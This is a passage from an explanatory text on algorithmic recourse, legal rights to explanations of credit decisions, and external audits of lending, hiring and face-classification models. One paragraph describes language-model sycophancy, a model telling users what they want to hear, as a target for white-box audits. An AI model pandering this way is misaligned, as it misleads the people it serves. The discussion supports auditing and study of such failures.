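Which of these is "nearest" depends on $d$. If $d$ simply adds up the changes in dollars, cutting debt is nearest. If it adds up their squares, the best answer is a mixture, with about $3,100 more income and $4,600 less debt. Wachter and colleagues recommend

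$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k},$$

where $\text{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance between people's values of feature $k$ and the median value. This makes a change count for less if people vary a lot on that feature, and it tends to alter only a few features, which keeps the explanation short. Suppose the MAD is $20,000 for income and $10,000 for debt. The income change then has a distance of 0.5 and the debt change 0.67, so the lender would now advise her to earn more. She would get different advice because of a setting that she never sees.

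Wachter and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam (LSAT) score and their race. They asked what would give each student an average prediction. For a black student with a predicted score below average, the answers were:

| Distance | Grade average | LSAT | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
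| Her actual data | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| Squared changes, unscaled | 5.3 | 28.9 | White |
| Squared changes, scaled by each feature's spread | 3.4 | 33.4 | White |
| Absolute changes, divided by MAD | 3.3 | 33.5 | White |

The unscaled distance produced an impossible grade average because grades have a much smaller range than exam scores, so changing them added little to the distance. Another student would have needed an average of 8.4. Wachter and colleagues also had to restrict race to its two recorded values, because the search otherwise proposed values such as −0.3.

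These explanations showed that the model used race, but the explanations for white students, which came from the same network, left race unchanged. A counterfactual that changes a person's race is evidence that the model's treatment of that person depends on race, but the absence of such a change is not evidence that race was irrelevant. A lender therefore could not clear itself of discrimination by showing that its explanations mention only income and debt.

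### From explanation to recourse

No student can act on advice to be white. Recourse is a change that a person can in fact make to obtain a better decision. Ustun, Spangher and Liu set out how to find it for linear models in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (2018). For a model with weights $w$ and approval threshold $t$, they look for the cheapest action $a$:

$$\min_{a}\; \text{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot (x + a) \ge t, \quad a_j = 0 \text{ if feature } j \text{ cannot change}.$$

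Each remaining feature can change only by amounts on a fixed list, such as steps of $500. This turns the search into an integer programme, a type of problem that standard software can solve and prove it has found the best solution. An integer programme can also handle features with only a few values, such as whether someone has a savings account, and changes whose difficulty grows faster than their size.

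Suppose the applicant above can pay off at most $5,000 this year and raise her income by at most $4,000. Neither change is enough on its own, but she can combine them. If a dollar of each takes her the same effort, the easiest plan is to pay off the full $5,000, which adds 1.5 to her score, and earn $2,500 more, which adds the other 0.5. If she could raise her income by only $2,000, her best possible score would be −0.1, and the software would certify that she has no recourse.

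This certificate is probably the most useful part of the method for an auditor. She can run the programme on every refused applicant, count how many have no way to get a loan, and compare the groups. Two groups with equal refusal rates may differ greatly on this measure. For example, if a model takes off three points for anyone under 25, many young applicants can only wait until they turn 25, while older applicants with the same score could get the loan by paying off a debt.

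The guarantee applies only to linear models and to the actions someone has listed as possible. If the lender assumes that everyone can raise their income by $20,000, the software will report that nearly everyone has recourse, even though an applicant who cares for a sick parent may have none.

### When one change brings others

So far each feature has moved on its own. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, object that counterfactual explanations tell a person where she needs to get to but not how to get there. They propose searching for the cheapest intervention instead, and following its effects on the other features:

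$$\min_{a}\; \text{cost}(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f\big(x(a)\big) \ge t.$$

Here $x(a)$ is the applicant's whole record after she has acted and the consequences have followed.

In the lender's example, a higher income may also affect debt. Suppose the applicant would pay off $2,500 of debt for each extra $10,000 she earns. Each extra $10,000 of income then adds 2 + 0.75 = 2.75 to her score, so she needs only about $7,300 more income, not $10,000. Suppose instead that she can earn more only by taking a course, and must borrow $5,000 for every $10,000 it adds to her income. Each extra $10,000 then adds just 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so she needs $40,000 more. If she followed the original advice and raised her income by only $10,000, she would owe $5,000 more and be refused again.

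Both cases have the same causal diagram, in which income affects debt, so she cannot work out from the diagram alone how much more she must earn. According to the review *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Karimi and others later proved more generally that nobody can guarantee recourse without the full causal model, including the equations that say how strongly each feature affects the others. With only the diagram, their methods can still find actions that will work with high probability. Lenders rarely have even the diagram, for the same reasons that make counterfactual fairness hard to apply.

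Wachter and colleagues had anticipated some of this and defended treating the features as independent. Counterfactuals can help people find mistakes in their data. If a lender has recorded an applicant's income as $30,000 instead of $50,000, correcting it does not change her debt, so treating the two as independent gives the right answer. They also thought it unrealistic to expect companies to build an accurate causal model and explain it to the public. This is a good defence of using counterfactuals to check or contest a decision, but it is of little help to someone who is about to borrow money for a course.

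### Hidden assumptions

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan examine counterfactuals together with the older American practice of telling refused borrowers the principal reasons for a decision. Both highlight only a few features, and both rely on easily overlooked assumptions that must hold for such advice to work.

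One assumption behind counterfactual explanations is that a change in a feature corresponds to a clear action. "Reduce your debt by $6,700" roughly fits this assumption. But an applicant told to "increase your time in your current job by two years" can only wait, and two applicants may need to do quite different things to raise their income by the same amount.

Another assumption is that the training data can show how hard different changes are. The MAD distance relies on this when it treats a $20,000 change in income as equivalent to a $10,000 change in debt because people's incomes and debts typically vary by those amounts. But the spread of incomes across a population is weak evidence of how easily a teacher on a fixed pay scale could earn more.

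Barocas and colleagues also point out that changing a feature can affect other parts of a person's life. The applicant could sell her car to pay off her debt, then lose her job because she can no longer get to work. And many decisions have more than two outcomes. A lender may approve her at a score of 0 but charge 18% interest, so the smallest change that gets her a loan may not get her one worth taking.

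They list two further assumptions about the model itself, that it is stable over time and monotonic. A monotonic model never penalises someone for going further in the recommended direction. The linear rule above has this property, but a large model built from many flow-charts may approve an applicant at $50,000 and refuse her at $55,000 if a few past borrowers near the higher figure defaulted. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) makes the same point about complex models and adds that advice can fail because other features change while the person follows it. In its example, a loan applicant is two years older by the time she has done what the bank suggested, and she assumes that the explanation still holds. The paper proposes an "Explanation Card" to accompany such explanations.

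Trying to satisfy these assumptions creates new difficulties. To give an applicant advice that suits her, the lender would need to know a lot about her life and decide which sacrifices are reasonable, although counterfactual explanations were meant to leave those choices to her. Many counterfactuals are also true of the same decision, and the lender chooses which to disclose. This gives it a good deal of power, and it could suggest changes that benefit its own business.

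More disclosure would limit that power, but Barocas and colleagues note that it conflicts with keeping the model hidden. The lender's rule is an extreme case, because two explanations reveal all of it. The lender told the applicant that she would just qualify with an income of $50,000 and debts of $30,000, or with an income of $40,000 and debts of about $23,300. The straight line through those two points separates every approved applicant from every refused one. A model with hundreds of features and a curved boundary would take far more queries to reconstruct.

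### When the lender changes the model

Suppose the applicant spends a year paying off $6,700 and reaches a score of 0, but the lender has meanwhile raised its threshold to 0.5 and refuses her again. An extra $10,000 of income would not have been enough either. She now needs $12,500 more income or $8,300 less debt than she had when she first applied.

The cheapest advice is especially fragile because it takes people exactly to the threshold. If retraining is as likely to lower her new score as to raise it, she has about a 50% chance of a second refusal, however small the changes are. She can reduce the risk by aiming higher. The table assumes that retraining shifts her score by a random amount with a normal distribution around zero and a standard deviation of 0.5:

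| Score she aims for | Extra income needed | Chance of a second refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 | 50% |
| 0.5 | $12,500 | 16% |
| 1.0 | $15,000 | 2% |

How often the advice fails in practice depends on how often a lender retrains its model, how much its data change and whether it moves the approval threshold. A failure rate measured on one dataset is therefore weak evidence of the rate at another lender. If a recession leads a lender to tighten its criteria, nearly all of its recent advice could become invalid at once.

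Robust recourse methods build in a margin for changes to the model. An early one, ROAR, looks for a change the applicant can make that will still work after the worst alteration of the model within some limit. *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* (2025) notes that this protection can require substantially more effort from the applicant, and examines how much of that extra effort is necessary. Earlier work had found the optimal robust recourse when every weight in the model could move by up to a fixed amount. The 2025 paper gives an algorithm that provably finds it under tighter limits on the overall change, for linear models and their close relatives such as logistic regression.

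The lender's rule shows why the limit matters. Suppose that each of its three numbers (2, 3 and 1) could move by up to 0.1 in the direction that hurts the applicant. The worst possible rule is then

$$1.9 \times \text{income} - 3.1 \times \text{debt} - 1.1.$$

With debts of $30,000, she would need an income of about $54,700 to be safe, a rise of $14,700 instead of $10,000. But if the three changes can add up to at most 0.1, the worst case is that the whole change falls on the weight for income, and a rise of about $12,600 is enough. An unnecessarily pessimistic assumption about retraining would make her earn over $2,000 a year more than she needs to.

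If the model does not change, she will have earned or repaid more than she needed to. Earlier work that solved the case where every weight can move by up to a fixed amount also found that predictions of the future model, even unreliable ones, can reduce the changes that robust recourse requires of a person. *Optimal Robust Recourse with $L^p$-Bounded Model Change* criticizes that work for giving no concrete way to obtain such predictions. The lender is in the best position to make them, since it knows when it plans to retrain and whether it expects to tighten its criteria. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) tries to produce lasting advice with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

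A margin is less helpful when applicants compete for a fixed number of places, as in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition* (2026). Suppose a lender can fund 100 loans and gives them to the 100 highest scorers, the lowest of whom scores 0. It tells 40 refused applicants how to reach 0, and they all do. Now 140 people are at or above the old cut-off, and the lender must still refuse 40 of them. If everyone aims for 0.5 instead, the cut-off rises further and the number of refusals stays the same. Across several datasets and models, the paper finds a trade-off between the validity of recourse and the effort it requires. In this setting, robust advice can help one person get a loan only if someone else loses one, so giving everyone more demanding advice would mostly waste their effort.

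A lender without such a limit could more simply promise that anyone who follows its advice within a year will get the loan under the old rule. This would move the risk of retraining from the applicant to the lender, which can bear it more easily, though the lender would take some losses if it had tightened the rule because defaults were rising. The promise would also have to exclude people whose circumstances had otherwise worsened.

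### What the law requires

European and American law give some people a right to an explanation of a single decision, but neither requires exactly what a counterfactual provides. In the EU, the main source is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law permits such a decision, the person can ask for human intervention, give her view and contest the result. Articles 13 to 15 entitle her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in recital 71, which is part of the regulation's non-binding introduction.

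Scholars disagreed for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that it contained no binding right of this kind. They recommended that companies give counterfactuals anyway, for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, including those in which a human had taken part. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Selbst and Powles replied that the question was badly framed, because the GDPR's various rights together required an explanation in practice.

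The EU's Court of Justice largely sided with the second view in Case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by another company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the court's press release of 27 February 2025, *Automated credit assessment*, the customer is entitled to an explanation of how the decision about him was taken. The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that he can understand which of his personal data it used and how, and it cannot meet this duty just by handing over the algorithm.

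The Court added that it could be appropriate to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result, which comes close to endorsing counterfactuals. But a counterfactual alone would probably not be enough. An applicant told "You would have got the loan with $10,000 more income" would not learn that the lender also used debt or a postcode. The words "actually applied" also seem to rule out a post-hoc explanation that describes a different calculation with similar results. In a case like the Austrian one, a correct counterfactual requires both the credit agency's score and the operator's cut-off, which different companies may hold.

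A company that wants to protect its trade secrets must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot exempt such information from disclosure as a general rule. This partly resolves the conflict between giving useful explanations and keeping the model secret, although it adds another procedure for the customer. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its example, still describes scholars as divided over how much of a right to explanation the GDPR provides. It finds similar rights in the EU's Consumer Credit Directive and argues that the GDPR is an important guide to what lenders must explain under that directive.

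The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that covers some decisions with human involvement. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, it applies to decisions that an organisation bases on the output of most types of high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so after the Court's judgment it is likely to matter most for decisions that a human makes with a model's help.

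A counterfactual fits less well when a person makes the final decision. If a loan officer sees an applicant's score and then decides for himself, $10,000 more income would change the score but might not change his decision. The counterfactual also doesn't explain how much weight he gave the score, which is what the system's "role" seems to mean.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 but did not amend Article 86. It may still have weakened the right to an explanation until then, because it also postponed the rule that classifies these systems as high-risk. A lender could argue that it has no "high-risk" system to explain before that date. It could also rely on Article 111. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act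 by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that high-risk systems already in use before the new date mostly come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. One could reply that lawmakers would have said so if they had wanted to delay Article 86.

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must state the specific principal reasons and cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. It sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help. A second notice, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, must generally include the credit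 score, the range of possible scores and up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries (Federal Reserve Board, 2011).

CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) gave guidance on how these duties apply to complex algorithms. The bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents listed in CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, but the withdrawal did not repeal the duty to give specific reasons.

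The applicant's notice might list both "excessive debt" and "insufficient income" as principal reasons, while the nearest counterfactual mentions only one of them. But the counterfactual shows how much that factor would have to change, which the notice may not. The CFPB commentary does not require a lender to say how or why a factor counted against her, so "excessive debt" is an acceptable reason whether she needs to pay off $700 or $70,000.

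## Auditing a model from the outside

An applicant who learns why a model refused her still can't tell how it treats everyone else. That requires an audit, which tests the model systematically against a stated standard. Developers audit their own models, but they choose what to test and publish. Outside auditors include journalists, academics, regulators and firms that a company hires. ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS was an outside audit, and the dispute that followed was largely about which standard to apply.

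### The steps of an audit

Suppose an employer uses a model to choose whom to interview. The auditor first picks a decision to examine and a specific standard to judge it by, because "Is the model fair?" is too vague to test. She can test whether the model selects women at least 80% as often as men, or whether it rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. For the second test, someone must first establish who is qualified. She should choose the standard before she sees any results, because a model that fails one standard will often pass another.

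Next she needs access. Some companies sell their model through an interface that anyone can query. For a public body's tool, a records request may be enough, as it was for ProPublica. If the employer hires her, she may get much more, but the employer decides what she sees.

The auditor also needs test cases, which she can invent or sample. Two invented applications that differ only in the first name show whether the name changes the score, but they will miss proxies for gender, such as an employment gap, which is more common among mothers. A sample of real applicants includes the proxies, but the men and women in it may also differ in their qualifications, so a difference in selection rates doesn't by itself show that the model is unfair. An auditor should use both kinds of test case if she can.

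The auditor then runs the model, compares its results across groups and estimates how much of any gap could be due to chance. She publishes her method with the results so that others can repeat the test, and she runs the test again when the developer changes the model.

### The four-fifths rule and sampling error

For hiring in the United States, the usual standard is the four-fifths rule. Federal agencies generally treat it as evidence of adverse impact if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most-selected group. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, describes it as "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits*. The number to compare with 0.8 is the impact ratio:

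$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most-selected group}}.$$

Suppose the employer's model selects 60 of 200 men and 45 of 200 women. The rates are 30% and 22.5%, and the ratio is 0.75, so the model fails. But 200 people per group is a small sample. The standard error of the 7.5-point difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.30 \times 0.70}{200} + \frac{0.225 \times 0.775}{200}} \approx 0.044,$$

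and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −1 to 16 points. The data are compatible with a model that slightly favours women and with one that selects men about twice as often. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, the interval would run from about 5 to 10 points, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

A fair model can fail the four-fifths rule by chance in a sample this small. If the true selection rate is 30% for both groups, one observed rate will fall below four-fifths of the other about one time in seven. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap between 30% and 22.5%, the auditor needs about 540 people in each group.

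Large samples create the opposite problem. If a model selects 3,000 of 10,000 men and 2,500 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.83 and the model passes, although the 5-point gap is almost certainly real. The result also depends on whether one counts selections or rejections. A model that selects 90% of men and 75% of women also scores 0.83, but it rejects women two and a half times as often as men. An auditor should therefore report both rates and an interval for the difference, and treat the ratio as a reason to investigate further.

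Federal agencies are now much less likely to act on a ratio that suggests disparate impact. President Trump told them in a 2025 order to deprioritise disparate impact cases, and a federal memo argued in June 2026 that such enforcement contradicts Title VII, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), one of the field's best-known audits, needed no cooperation from the companies whose products it examined. It tested three commercial services, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a face in a photograph as male or female. All three companies sold this feature through a public interface, and none had published accuracy figures for it on existing test sets.

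Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one existing test set and 86.2% of another, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries for their range of skin colour and for having many women in parliament. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers counted types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker. They used skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and each cover a wide range of skin colours.

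They ran the test in April and May 2017 and found these error rates:

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

(Buolamwini and Gebru define the error rate as one minus the PPV, but their figures only add up if it is the share of each group's faces that a service mislabelled.)

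A company could truthfully have advertised 88% to 94% accuracy on this test set. Separate figures for men and women, or for darker and lighter skin, would still not have shown the worst result, which was for darker women. They were 21.3% of the people in the set but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. Sampling error can't explain the disparity. The set included about 270 darker women, so the 95% interval for IBM's error rate on them is about 29% to 40%, while IBM got only about one lighter man wrong.

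Image quality was a more serious worry, because the European portraits were generally sharper and better posed than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by looking at South Africa alone, where the photographs were consistent and 91 of the 437 members had lighter skin. The pattern was the same, and all of Microsoft's errors were on darker-skinned women. But some of these subgroups are small. There were only about 27 lighter-skinned South African women, and a service that makes no mistakes on 27 faces could still have a true error rate of about 10%.

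The audit could not determine the cause. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might be associated with face shapes or styles of dress and hair that were rare in the training data, but the companies had not said what data they used. The portraits were an easy test, with cooperative subjects facing the camera, so error rates on ordinary photographs would probably have been higher.

### What the named companies changed

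In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test on the same faces to see whether naming the companies had made a difference. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Microsoft's had started at 20.8%, so its new rate was at most about 3%. Overall error rates fell by 5.72 to 8.3 points.

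Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had left out. Amazon mislabelled 31.37% of the darker women and Kairos 22.50%, although their overall error rates were 8.66% and 6.60%. Amazon's error rate for darker women was close to those of IBM and Face++ before the first audit publicly named them.

The contrast is good evidence that publicity worked, but not proof. Nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, from a worse start. The named companies also knew that the next test would probably use the published set of 1,270 portraits, so they could have improved more on those faces than on faces in general. A third test on new photographs would have helped to settle this.

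### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a different kind of failure in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). American health systems used a commercial algorithm to pick out patients who needed extra care. It gave each patient a risk score based on how much it predicted their care would cost. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

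Suppose that Black and white patients with a score of 80 both go on to cost $8,000 a year, but the Black patients have four chronic illnesses on average and the white patients have three. An auditor who checks the scores against costs will find them equally accurate for both groups. To discover that the Black patients are sicker than white patients with the same score, she must compare the scores with a measure of health.

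Obermeyer and colleagues could make that comparison because they had patients' records from inside a health system, including the scores, costs and diagnoses. An outsider with only query access could have sent the algorithm thousands of invented patients and learned exactly how it weighed each input, but not how ill real patients with a given score were. The algorithm's formula would not have shown this either. The correction was to predict something closer to health, and an auditor could see the need for it only by knowing what the developer had trained the algorithm to predict.

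### How much access an auditor needs

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access into levels. For the employer's interview model they would work out roughly like this:

| Access | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit applications and see the results |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as the probability behind each yes or no |
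| White-box | See and copy the whole model, trace its calculations and retrain it |
| De facto white-box | Run any test on the model through the developer's computers, without being able to copy it |
| Outside-the-box | See the training data, code, documents and internal test results, and learn how the employer uses the model |

Outside-the-box access is separate from the other kinds of access, and an auditor can have it without querying the model. It can include help from the developer's staff, who may know why the training data leave out part-time workers or how long it took to find settings that worked.

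Casper and colleagues mainly object that black-box audits can find failures but can't rule them out. A model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone can test, so the auditor must guess which ones matter. A developer who knows the test can change the model's answers to the test cases without fixing the underlying fault. The auditor also can't test a system's parts separately, for instance to check whether a filter is hiding faults in the model.

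Casper and colleagues illustrate the value of white-box access with sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. An auditor who suspects that a model gives different answers to conservatives and liberals can't be sure however many answers she compares. If she could read the model's internal values, and no classifier could tell from them which kind of user the model was talking to, that would be much stronger evidence that the model won't pander to users' politics. An auditor could look for information about sex or race in the same way, although Casper and colleagues admit that methods for interpreting a model's internals are still imperfect.

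Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that any useful audit needs at least black-box access. Such access gives evidence about how the actual system behaves, works for any type of model, and carries less risk than stronger access. They do not settle when an auditor needs more. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient.

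How much an auditor needs beyond query access depends a good deal on the model. Most of Casper and colleagues' examples of white-box methods involve large neural networks, where hidden failures are hard to find by guessing inputs. An auditor can learn nearly everything about a scorecard with eight inputs from a few hundred queries. For a hiring or lending model of moderate size, the training data and the definition of the outcome are probably more useful to a fairness auditor than the weights.

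Companies resist giving auditors more than a model's inputs and outputs because they want to protect trade secrets, and a leaked model could also help people misuse it. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system than access to source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated and propose three kinds of safeguard against leaks. Auditors can send their tests to the developer's computers and get back only the results, perhaps after practising on a mock version of the model. They can work at the developer's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear sites. The law can also bind them to confidentiality and forbid conflicts of interest, as it does for financial auditors.

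Casper and colleagues add that a company's own employees may be a greater danger to its secrets than auditors, since competitors regularly try to hire them. This is a fair reply to the claim that secrecy makes deeper audits impossible, but it is less convincing as a claim that the problem is solved. An auditor could reconstruct the model from some combinations of results, and Casper and colleagues say that designing a remote interface that is both flexible and secure is still an open research problem. These concerns mostly don't apply to documents about what a model predicts and whom the training data cover, which a company can show to an auditor under an ordinary confidentiality agreement.

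### Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require audits of commercial hiring algorithms. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race, and by the two combined. If the tool gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.4 has complied with it, although it may have broken other laws.

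For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents about five months after the law took effect. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%).

Nobody outside can know whether the 95% of employers with no published audit were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by people. Two employers can therefore use identical software, and only the one that says its recruiters give the score the most weight has to publish an audit. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". A missing report might mean that the employer has no such tool, has decided the law doesn't apply, or has done the audit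 and kept it private.

An employer has a good reason to keep a bad audit private. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, but a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue under federal law. Published audits therefore probably show better results than audits as a whole. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of 386 impact ratios were above 0.8.

### Auditing the audits

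Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over 18 months collecting every published audit they could find. By early November 2024 they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits, one for each combination of a tool and a job. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, though an industry report found that over 98% use software to track applicants.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex. The 53% fits quite well with Wright and colleagues' result, though it sounds much worse. Each audit reports ratios for many groups, and if each ratio independently has a 4% chance of being below 0.8, an audit with 20 ratios has a 56% chance of containing at least one that low. Some of the low ratios must also be noise from small groups, so the 53% doesn't measure the share of tools that discriminate.

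The high ratios are no more reliable, because 83% of the audits lacked race or sex for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has $a$ known applicants, of whom the tool selected $s$, and $x$ applicants gave no details, the group's true selection rate lies somewhere in

$$\frac{s}{a+x} \;\le\; \text{selection rate} \;\le\; \frac{s+x}{a+x}.$$

Suppose a tool selects 30% of men and 54 of 200 women (27%). The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.90, well above 0.8, but another 100 applicants did not state their sex. If all 100 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 54/300 = 18% and the ratio 0.60. If all were women whom it selected, the ratio would be 1.71. Across the audits that gave enough information, 70% of the ratios would be below 0.8 in the worst case.

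Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the worst case is very unlikely. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the share fell to 28%. That is still a lot of uncertainty for a number that many readers will treat as conclusive. An auditor could reduce it with little extra work by reporting how often the tool selected people with missing details, though the law does not require this.

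Some of the ratios were calculated from invented data. The law allows this "test data" when there are too few real applicants, and 16% of the reports used it. One auditor had generated the applicants' scores at random, which makes the groups come out about equal whatever the tool does. The law also lets auditors pool applicants from several employers, and a reader often couldn't tell how many of them, if any, had applied to the employer that posted the report. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted reports on HireVue's tools that seemed to include results from the same analyses.

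The auditors also calculated impact ratios differently. An impact ratio compares each group with the most-selected group, so it should never exceed 1. But 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, usually because the auditor had used a different group as the baseline.

Auditors themselves have raised some of these problems. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), written by an auditing company that built software for the law, lists data quality, the choice of groups and the impact ratio itself among the things other cities should improve.

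### Enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. A rejected applicant will rarely have grounds to complain, because she probably doesn't know that a tool scored her or how much weight the employer gave it. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published in 2024, and Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action a year later.

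In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 helpline, 75% never reached the department. The department's staff had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

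The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including handling complaints better and, where appropriate, asking employers to demonstrate their tools. Demonstrations could be important because they may show whether recruiters actually treat a score as one factor among many.

Since then the department has gained a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, along with a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the areas the department is scrutinising and advises companies to make an inventory of their hiring tools. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* also tells employers to expect stronger enforcement. These forecasts are plausible, but they come from firms that sell legal advice or audits. New York City Council's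 *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how these tools affect employees, but Local Law 144 still leaves employers to decide whether it covers them.

Since January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). This avoids the oddity of New York's law, which requires employers to measure a disparity but not to act on it. But without published audits, applicants in Illinois may find it harder to learn that a disparity exists.

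### What a passed audit establishes

Suppose an auditor reports a ratio of 0.95 for an employer's tool and says it passed. The result applies only to the version she tested, the applicants in her data, the cut-off she used and the groups she compared. Local Law 144 does not require her to compare groups by age, disability or pregnancy.

A vendor can quickly replace the version that was audited. By the time Raji and Buolamwini repeated the Gender Shades test, all three companies had replaced the products in the original table. Those changes were improvements, but an update could also make a tool worse, so a report posted in January is weak evidence about software that the vendor retrains in March. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell whether a tool had changed between its 2023 and 2024 audits, because the reports didn't include version numbers.

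The cut-off can matter even more. Suppose a tool scores 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 in each group score above the median, so the impact ratio under Local Law 144 is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 16 of them are from the first group and 4 from the second, the ratio at that cut-off is 0.25.

Pooling different jobs can hide a gap in much the same way:

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
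|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Office jobs | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Both together | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 1.00 |

This problem may be practical as well as theoretical. Hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role, according to a Stanford study reported in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026).

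Equal selection rates also don't show whether the tool picks the right people, which was Dwork and colleagues' complaint about demographic parity. To check this, an auditor needs records of how well people did the job, but those records usually don't exist for applicants the employer rejected.

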